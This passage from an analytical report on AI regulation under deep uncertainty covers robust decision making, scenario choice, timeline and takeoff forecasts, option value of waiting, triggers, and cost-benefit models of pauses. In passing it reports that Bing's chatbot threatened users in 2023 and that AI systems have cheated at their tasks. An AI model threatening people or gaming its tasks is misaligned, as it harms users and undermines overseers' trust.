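The methods described so far compare a fixed list of policies across a few possible futures. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, developed a more elaborate approach called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to designing a policy around one best estimate of the future.

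Analysts begin by asking decision-makers what they want to achieve, what they could do and what they are unsure about. They then use computer models to test each candidate policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. They search the results for conditions in which a policy tends to fail, revise the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), also from RAND, recommends using AI forecasts to construct a range of scenarios instead of trying to find the best policy for a single estimate.

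For the three AI policies, analysts could vary the level of hazard, the competence of the regulator and the share of developers beyond its reach. They might find that reporting fails mainly when the hazard is high and many developers are out of reach. In the simple example, reporting scores much lower than licensing in B, so an obvious revision is to start with reporting and switch to licensing if the reports reveal a high hazard and the regulator has proved competent. Suppose that starting licensing late loses 10 of the 80 points it would score in B. The revised policy then scores 95, 70 and 45 in A, B and C. This is better than plain reporting in B and equal to it elsewhere, so nobody who accepts the scores has a reason to choose plain reporting. The revision works only if there is time to switch and legislators can tell B from C before switching.

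Analysts who use this approach usually look for a robust option, meaning one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) point out in *Tough enough?* that this standard can be formulated in several ways. Which option is robust can also depend on what score counts as acceptable. If the pass mark is 45, reporting passes in all three futures and is clearly the robust option. If it is 60, licensing passes in two futures and reporting in only one. People who disagree about how much danger is acceptable can therefore disagree about which policy is robust, even if they agree on every score.

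RAND lists water planning, energy and coastal protection among the areas where it uses robust decision making. Seven American states used the method to look for ways to make water supplies from the Colorado River less vulnerable. The analysts on that project could rely on models of how rivers behave. An analyst of AI rules would need a model of how companies, regulators and rival countries behave, and the results would be no more reliable than that model.

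### Attempts to use it for AI

Several recent papers recommend robust decision making for AI. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed. Mengesha also argues that policies that depend on contested forecasts tend to end in gridlock, or to fail when the forecasts turn out wrong. The paper proposes a public registry of crisis scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis. Mengesha argues for robust decision making but does not use it to test any policy.

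*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) also recommends the approach for deciding which emergency capabilities a government should pay for. It suggests favouring capabilities that are useful in many futures or that give cheap protection against the most severe ones. This works well for emergency preparations, which rarely make things worse, but it is less useful for licensing, which is expensive and does harm if it fails.

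*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, which RAND researchers tried at a workshop in June 2024. Twelve participants read about two happy futures set in 2045 and worked backwards to the decisions that might have led there. They also studied earlier technologies such as electricity. The organisers deliberately left out doomsday scenarios, so the workshop did not test how any policy would perform in a catastrophe.

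*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a large computer search. It studied three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For political manipulation alone, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, which gives more than 2 billion possible combinations. A language model rewrote short stories about each harm to show a given set of measures in force, and a model trained to match the public's ratings scored how severe the harm then seemed. The researchers combined these scores with their own cost estimates and the public's views of each measure, then used a search algorithm to find good combinations. The algorithm selected a few cheap, popular measures when the three factors had equal weight, and many more when reducing harm had priority.

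This shows how much a policy ranking can depend on values. But Barnett and colleagues measured how much less harmful the stories seemed, which may differ from how much harm the measures would prevent. They also varied the weights far more than the futures, since each harm had only three starting stories. Robust decision making would have needed a much wider range of conditions, including ones in which companies evade the measures.

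None of these projects tested a rule for frontier AI the way RAND tests water plans. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) finds that none of the major AI governance frameworks includes systematic simulation of a rule's effects either. EU officials consulted widely on the AI Act and assessed its impact, but they did not simulate how companies might adapt, including through evasion and capture. So nobody has yet modelled the difference between futures B and C for a major AI law.

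### Futures that nobody has listed

All these methods need a list of futures. Manski acknowledges that decision theory leaves out "unknown unknowns", the possibilities that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central problem for frontier AI, because analysts cannot assign a probability to an event they have not imagined. It also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing worse than past disasters can happen.

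They propose writing detailed stories of catastrophes first and putting numbers on them afterwards, an idea they take from American terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta on 19 September 2023, and specified the street corner, the explosive, the radioactive material and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but insurers could work out which of their customers were inside the contaminated area.

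For AI, an agency would write a story of this type and send it to a group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to estimate risks. The underwriters would estimate the chance of the event in a given period and how much damage it would do, taking account of any real incidents. The agency would combine their answers with earlier ones, publish the story and the new risk estimate, and write another story. If the underwriters put the chance of one catastrophe at 1 in 2,000 a year and the damage at $400 billion, that catastrophe would add $200 million a year to the expected loss.

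Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently. This seems wise, since someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story may come to think it more likely than it is. They also want each story to include points at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. An analyst could find out what a rule would have to do to justify its score by going through the stages and asking whether audits or licensing would have stopped the AI from helping, or whether tighter control of laboratories would have done more.

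The estimates are less convincing than the stories. Underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Every added detail also makes a story less likely, so the estimates for a few dozen stories would cover only a small part of the total risk. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, their process gives better estimates than observed history alone. This is a low standard, because the estimated risk of extinction from AI would be zero if it were based only on observed history. They also accept that the process cannot remove the uncertainty.

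### Who chooses the futures?

Whoever chooses the scenarios can change which policy comes out best without changing any scores. In the three-policy example, if a supporter of licensing leaves out future C, the worst scores become 40 for no new rule, 55 for reporting and 70 for licensing, so people who use maximin will choose licensing. The same omission can skew an expected-value calculation, because leaving out a future amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

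Dividing a future into several versions can have the same effect. Some analysts treat all the futures they list as equally likely when they know nothing about the probabilities, which Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary. If A, B and C are equally likely, reporting has the highest average score, at 65. But if someone splits B into three futures, with a competent national agency, competent state agencies and a competent international body, and gives each of them B's scores, licensing averages 66 and reporting 61. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem because repeating a future changes neither the worst score nor the largest regret.

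Minimax regret has a different weakness. Its answer can depend on policies nobody would choose. Suppose the legislature also considers a moratorium that scores 30 in A, 95 in B and 10 in C. Its largest regret is 70, so it comes last. But its high score in B raises the largest regret of reporting from 25 to 40, while that of licensing stays at 30. The legislature would therefore switch from reporting to licensing.

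Manski calls it "conflating science and advocacy" when researchers choose assumptions to reach a conclusion they have already decided on. He says the list of futures is subjective but should be credible, with support from theory and data where possible. Mengesha wants an independent panel with rotating members to choose the scenarios, partly to prevent capture. After the 2024 workshop, Lempert and colleagues suggested that participants write the scenarios themselves next time. Lempert (2025) argues more generally in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that experts should use several models and work out solutions with the people affected, because relying on predictions can undermine trust.

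A simpler protection is to publish the scores and let opponents add their own futures and policies. Someone who fears capture will insist on including future C, as someone who trusts regulators will with B. If a policy does well on a list that includes both futures, neither person can easily dismiss the result as rigged.

Under maximin, however, anyone could defeat reporting by adding a future in which published reports help a careless developer take the lead and cause an extinction, and any other policy could be defeated the same way. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is meant to exclude far-fetched futures, but as Sunstein notes, calling a threat unrealistic involves a judgement about its probability. The sceptic is therefore partly right, since even people who use maximin have to decide which futures are too unlikely to include. That is still easier than agreeing on exact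 probabilities, because someone who puts the chance of C at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% can both agree to include it.

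## How do timelines and takeoff speed bear on acting now or waiting?

In the three-future example, the revised policy started with reporting and moved to licensing later, so it depended on legislators having time to switch. How much time they have depends on when powerful AI arrives and how fast it improves after that, and forecasters disagree about both.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, has some of the shortest timelines. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's central estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

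In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

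They changed their minds mainly because of work by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which had spent 11 weeks investigating the AI company Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, measured by a score that combines many tests. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the estimate by Lifland and colleagues. Their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%.

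This is evidence, but it comes from one company and the 80% is a guess. METR concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. Several other methods that Lifland and colleagues tried gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The mid-2028 date relies on people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower.

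That trial appears in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which is also the source of the slower forecasts in this table.

| Forecast | Made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
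| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | By early 2026 | AGI | 2030s |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| The same survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of milestone, since the last two rows come from the same survey and are 69 years apart. The researchers who answered that survey also had not seen the progress of the past three years. But RAND describes a group who still think present methods will reach fundamental limits and put AGI in the 2050s or later. It also finds that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

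The November dates are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so they are a baseline without strict rules. Anyone who uses them to judge a pause has to work out separately how the pause would change them.

### Takeoff is a separate question

AI could reach human level soon and then improve gradually, or reach it late and then improve very fast. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that if this rate continued, takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

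People who expect a gradual takeoff think AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. Each step would have visible effects and give governments some warning. Others think that once AI can do most of the research, years of progress could take weeks or months, perhaps inside a company that has told nobody. RAND also describes a third view, in which shortages of hardware, data or new ideas delay superintelligence until a decade or more after research is fully automated. METR's estimated speed-up of 1.7 times would be expected partway through a gradual takeoff, but it could also be the start of a fast one.

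The speed at which the economy adopts AI is separate from both timelines and takeoff speed. If takeoff is fast and adoption is slow, a company could have vastly superhuman systems while the public still uses ordinary products. Regulators who judged the danger by the effects of those products would then be assessing the wrong systems.

### The cost of slow lawmaking

The EU needed almost three years to pass its AI Act, from the proposal in April 2021 to the parliament's vote in March 2024, and most of the Act's duties took effect later. If powerful AI has the same chance of arriving every year and the median wait is *m* years, a rule that needs *d* years to take effect has a 2^(−*d*/*m*) chance of doing so before powerful AI arrives. The table uses this formula.

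| Median wait for powerful AI | Rule takes 1 year | Rule takes 3 years | Rule takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 2 years | 71% | 35% | 18% |
| 5 years | 87% | 66% | 50% |
| 10 years | 93% | 81% | 71% |
| 20 years | 97% | 90% | 84% |

If a legislature spends two years gathering evidence before it starts on a three-year law, the last column applies instead of the middle one. With a median wait of two years, gathering evidence first halves the chance that the law is in time, from 35% to 18%. With a median wait of ten years, the chance falls by only ten percentage points.

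Faster lawmaking also helps more when timelines are short, unless they are very short. Cutting lawmaking from three years to two adds 15 points to the chance that the law arrives in time if the median wait is two years, and 6 points if it is ten. If the median wait is only six months, the gain is less than 5 points, because even the faster law would almost certainly be too late. Someone who thinks medians of two and ten years are equally plausible should average the two probabilities for a three-year law, which gives 58%. Averaging the medians instead, to get six years, would give 71%, which is too optimistic.

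The constant yearly chance is a simplification. Someone who is sure that powerful AI will arrive between one and two years from now should expect a rule that takes one year to be in time and a rule that takes three years to be too late. Takeoff speed also matters if the rule can still help after AI first reaches human level. With a median wait of two years, a rule that takes three years has a 59% chance of taking effect before the end of an 18-month takeoff, but only a 37% chance if takeoff lasts two months.

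### What each kind of rule needs

The next table applies the same thinking to the main kinds of rule. It is based on reasoning rather than data, since nobody has seen a takeoff.

| Rule | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Published safety plans are out of date within weeks | Outsiders can compare plans over several years and press for changes |
| Incident reporting | Few incidents happen before AI is far more capable | Reports accumulate and can guide later rules |
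| Audits | A yearly audit could miss the whole takeoff | Auditors can improve their methods from one model to the next |
| Licensing | It could stop a dangerous system, but officials have little time to judge one | Officials gain experience, but companies spend longer waiting for approval |
| Liability | It affects only what companies do beforehand, as courts are too slow | Early cases show companies what counts as careless |
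| Compute thresholds | Better software could make a threshold meaningless within weeks | A threshold still goes out of date, but an agency has time to revise it |
| Export controls | Existing controls may decide who is ahead, but new ones have no time to work | Controls can slow rivals for years, but rivals can also build their own chips |
| Moratorium | It has to begin before takeoff does | It can begin later, but has to hold for longer |

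Rules that apply when a company releases a model to the public don't cover models the company uses only internally, which are the ones that matter most in a fast takeoff. RAND points out that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes requiring companies to register frontier models with the government whether or not they plan to release them.

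Learning from incidents requires both a slow takeoff and weaker systems that fail in ways that reveal what stronger ones will do. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. That record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

### RAND on planning for short timelines

RAND sets out a common argument for planning as if AGI were near. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and regulation may be chaotic. If it comes in 2050, governments will have paid early for technical staff and testing facilities that are useful anyway.

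On the other hand, money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems. Hasty rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and hinder defensive uses of AI. People tend to underestimate these drawbacks because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The argument for preparing could also justify almost any amount of spending if taken to extremes.

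The first argument is mostly about staff and testing facilities, and the second is mostly about restrictions on companies. RAND makes a similar distinction between policies that make sense on any timeline and policies that depend on a particular one. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends and forums for international coordination are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The case for strict safety requirements in the near term depends on short timelines, while the case for a wait-and-see approach to the job market depends on longer ones. RAND wants officials to say openly which timeline they are assuming and to revisit that assumption as evidence comes in.

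This is sensible, but governments may need years to build such expertise, so the first group of policies is less useful if the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027. RAND admits that many of its preparations may not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines, and advises governments to start immediately on whatever they can do quickly. The distinction also doesn't help a legislature whose members disagree about timelines and have to vote on licensing.

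RAND also recommends different timing for different fields. Governments should tie security rules to capabilities that AI systems have demonstrated, and plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are. Governments can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages before helping workers, but they have to prepare the money and retraining schemes years ahead.

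### The evidence dilemma

A security rule that responds to demonstrated abilities takes effect only after someone demonstrates them, which may be too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which experts wrote with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

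Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in a 2024 article that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only when the evidence of risk meets a high standard. One of the four milestones they proposed was research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Casper and colleagues reply that the milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. They add that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties the article did not disclose, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

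The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. They wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction against. Casper and colleagues describe them as holding that policymakers should stay noncommittal and not act on speculative estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, objects that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law, and points out that governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities.

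Tokson also thinks people can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying three probabilities: that researchers build AI more capable than humans, that its aims conflict with ours, and that it then wipes us out. Each stage has some precedent, such as AI that beats people at chess, systems that cheated at their tasks, and species that humans drove extinct. But small disagreements about each stage compound. Chances of 50%, 40% and 50% give a 10% risk of extinction, while someone who halves each of them gets about 1%. People can use the method to see where they disagree, but it doesn't produce the agreed figure that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

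Tokson concludes on maximin grounds that governments should regulate now, and rejects even a flexible wait-and-see approach. As discussed earlier, a weakness of this conclusion is that a bad rule could make the worst case worse.

Casper and colleagues answer the sceptics better by arguing that evidence is scarce partly because there are so few rules. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure, and many of them work for the industry or take its money. Tobacco and oil companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

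They therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it strengthens the case for a process rule that would produce more evidence. They list 15 such measures, including risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one of them in February 2025, a few months before California passed its law.

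The two sides are close on these measures. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a registry and incident reporting, though they gave regulators no particular role. Winter and Bullock, who oppose strict rules for now, support reporting because it places so little burden on companies. They estimate that one Biden administration proposal would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, recommends that policymakers set up reporting that generates evidence.

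One objection to process rules is that reports from companies could mislead regulators into thinking a dangerous model is safe. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, but they count only unnecessary paperwork. Another objection is that reports will lead to stricter rules. They answer that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. Their answer is convincing as long as officials weigh the evidence fairly. However, a process rule cannot by itself stop a dangerous project, and if timelines are short, there may be no time to pass a substantive rule once the reports come in.

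### When waiting has value

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), a post for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, applies the idea to AI laws. A legislature that acts now loses some flexibility to respond once it understands the problem, so the law has to be worth more than the flexibility it gives up.

Suppose a rule is equally likely to be good or bad, and officials will know which after two years. A good rule is worth 100 points if it is in force when powerful AI arrives, and a bad one is worth minus 60. A permanent rule passed today is therefore worth 20 points on average. If officials wait and pass the rule only if it proves good, the average rises to 50 points, but they get nothing if powerful AI arrives in the meantime. They could also pass the rule now with a two-year expiry date and renew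 it only if it proves good.

| Median wait for powerful AI | Permanent rule now | Wait two years | Rule that expires in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| 2 years | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| 5 years | 20 | 38 | 43 |
| 10 years | 20 | 44 | 46 |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule if the median time until AI arrives is longer than about 18 months, assuming officials learn the truth within two years. If their evidence were right only 80% of the time, the median would have to exceed about 2.6 years. If it were right less than 62.5% of the time, waiting would never be better.

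The expiring rule does best in every row because it gives some protection during the two years and still lets officials use what they learn. But the table leaves out the cost of complying. If two years of compliance counted as a loss of 5 points, waiting would be better than the expiring rule at a median of ten years and worse at a median of two.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, gives three conditions for waiting to count as an option in this sense: a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses, and a real decision to make when the time comes. The risk of extinction violates the second condition. A government may also fail to meet the first, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, as Winter and Bullock warn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* also distinguishes waiting from running a pilot, which costs something but lets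 the company learn things it could not learn by watching others. Reporting laws and government testing are like pilots because they give a government information that it would otherwise get only if companies chose to share it.

Rinehart thinks the United States can wait partly because it already has consumer protection law, product recalls, the courts and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents on AI. Most of these work after something has gone wrong. Rinehart also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, which is an argument for reporting rules, at least at the federal level.

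Whether anyone learns from delay depends on where the knowledge comes from. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) finds that if regulators learn about harms by seeing people use AI, faster adoption is generally better because the harms come to light sooner. That makes sense for harms from which society can recover. It also suits a slow takeoff better than a fast one, because lessons from today's systems are more likely to apply to the next ones.

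Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that people can learn about both by using it and by letting time pass, since some side effects appear only after years. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody can reduce its scale once it has grown. Slowing down therefore has its own option value, because people can still stop at a low level if evidence of harm appears. An honest analysis has to count this risk of locking in the technology as well as Rinehart's concern about locking in a law.

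Their solution is a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result whatever private information the company has, even if the company cares too little about harm to others. A company that grows more slowly than the cap allows may have learned something worrying, and society benefits from its restraint, so the regulator doesn't need to push it to the limit. But the model includes only one company and a regulator that acts for society as a whole. It leaves out what critics of regulation fear most, which is that a foreign rival will overtake the company or that industry will influence the cap.

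### Triggers and expiry dates

Legislators can shorten the delay by writing a rule in advance that takes effect only when a specific event happens. Winter and Bullock recommend such if-then rules. If a warning sign appears a year before AI becomes dangerous, a law that takes effect within three months of the sign would be in time, while one that takes three years to write and pass would not. People who disagree about timelines can support the same trigger, since those who expect a long wait think the rule will stay unused for years.

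The trigger has to measure the right thing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base version. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, but they accept that this gives unelected officials more power.

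RAND warns against triggers that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. Experts find it hard to choose a threshold in advance, and they argue about what it means when AI crosses it. RAND does want concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI doing more than half of AI research. Reassessing first avoids an expensive response to a false alarm, but it takes time, and there may be very little time in a fast takeoff.

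A trigger based on the automation of research also depends on data that only the companies have. METR had to read Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff to produce its estimate, and outsiders still cannot see all of the evidence. RAND expects companies to be reluctant to share such figures because of competition and fear of regulation. An if-then rule that uses this trigger would therefore need a reporting rule too.

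Expiry dates have a similar weakness, because they help only if legislators really reconsider the rule when the date arrives. A company that knows a rule will soon lapse may also put off complying. Gibson and Tang's advice to revise rules as evidence comes in likewise helps only if legislators actually revise them, and Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect.

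A limit on regulation can have an expiry date too, like the three-year suspension of state laws in the draft Great American AI Act. The chance that powerful AI arrives during the suspension is 19% if the median wait for it is ten years, and 65% if the median wait is two years.

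## How much delay is a given cut in risk worth?

If powerful AI would soon cure most diseases, a rule that delays it would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Matthew Barnett estimated how many in the 2024 thread under Tabarrok's post. About 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive should support a one-year pause only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points.

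Kokotajlo agreed that this was the right threshold for such a person. He guessed that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points, which would justify it even for someone with an elderly relative dying of cancer. Barnett put the total chance of doom at not much above 10%, so he found it hard to see how any policy could cut it that much. He thought a pause might meet the 0.7-point threshold, but was sceptical of the reasons people had given for expecting it to help.

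Amalthea pointed out that the relevant figure is the chance of doom if someone builds AGI. If a person thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will build it and a 10% overall chance of doom, then their chance of doom given AGI is 20%. A pause could therefore reduce the risk by more than the overall figure suggests.

### What the 0.7% figure assumes

Suppose that developers could launch a powerful AI now with a chance *p* of killing everyone, or wait a year and reduce that chance by *s*. People alive today have a 1 − *p* chance of surviving a launch now. If developers wait, their chance is 0.993 × (1 − *p* + *s*), because 0.7% of people die during the year. Waiting improves their chance if *s* is more than about 0.7% × (1 − *p*). This threshold is lower when *p* is higher, because some of the people who die during the year would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

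The calculation also assumes that AI would prevent nearly all deaths, and that every death is equally bad however many years of life the person loses. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cut needed from a one-year pause (points) |
|---|---|
| Barnett's calculation | 0.7 |
| The chance of catastrophe is already 50% | 0.35 |
| The chance of catastrophe is already 80% | 0.14 |
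| AI would prevent only half of deaths | 0.35 |
| AI would give a dying person 10 more years, and a catastrophe would cost the average person 40 | 0.18 |

How soon AI would produce the cures matters less. Even if it needed ten years, a one-year pause would still delay them by a year and lead to roughly one more year of deaths that they could have prevented. The pause would lead to fewer extra deaths if doctors could use weaker AI to find the same cures in the meantime.

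Barnett's calculation also assumes that the pause works. Suppose that a failed pause adds 2 percentage points of risk, perhaps because the work moves to less careful developers abroad, and delays the cures as long as a successful one. If a successful pause cuts risk by 10 points, as Kokotajlo guessed, then a pause is worthwhile if its chance of working is above about 23%. That threshold rises to 54% if a successful pause cuts risk by 3 points, and to 90% if it cuts risk by 1 point. People who expect a small benefit from a pause therefore need far more confidence in the government running it to justify supporting one.

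### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but has a chance *δ* of ending the world each year. Society should keep going until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

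With growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which *γ* measures. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At *γ* = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and society should never start, at either value of *γ*. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

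In his second model, the risk occurs only once, at launch, and AI may also lengthen lives. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for 10% growth.

| *γ* | AI does not affect mortality | AI halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9% only to 7.1%, because at *γ* = 2 wellbeing has an upper limit. Longer lives matter much more. Jones explains that they are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change how long people can expect to live.

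Jones leaves out delay, but his numbers can also be used to estimate how large a cut in risk would justify it. With *γ* = 2 and a 3% risk at launch, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, assuming AI would halve mortality. If AI would bring only faster growth, a cut of about 0.14 points is enough. Barnett's figure is close to the first of these. Most of the loss from waiting comes from delayed medical benefits, so someone who doubts that AI will extend lives much should be far more willing to wait.

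Jones also leaves out safety work and a government that might make things worse. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's analysis in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adding safety progress during a pause and economic growth without AI. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pausing. The corrected version shows that some pause is best in cases that the original missed.

### Spending money instead of time

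A government can also try to buy safety without slowing AI down. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and works out the share of income, *s*, that people should spend on reducing its risk:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. With a 1% risk and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

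Jones intends this as a cautious estimate. In his main case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending could eliminate up to half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would eliminate a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of national income every year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges, the best amount averaged more than 8%. He places no value on future generations in any of these estimates. The best amount is zero only when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

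Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion using the value of a statistical life. They describe a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They think it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if later generations were ignored.

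The weak point is the assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar, since the programme would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand worlds like ours. That is plausible for the programme as a whole, but only about $10 billion of it would go to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest to pandemics. Their result is therefore little help in judging any particular AI rule. It also doesn't justify slowing AI down. They argue that a policy focused on the far future would burden people today, in part through very cautious regulation of technology, which might deprive them of cures.

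Jones assumes that more spending can only lower the risk, and Shulman and Thornley likewise leave out the chance that the programme backfires. This is easier to accept for research grants and vaccines than for licensing.

### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

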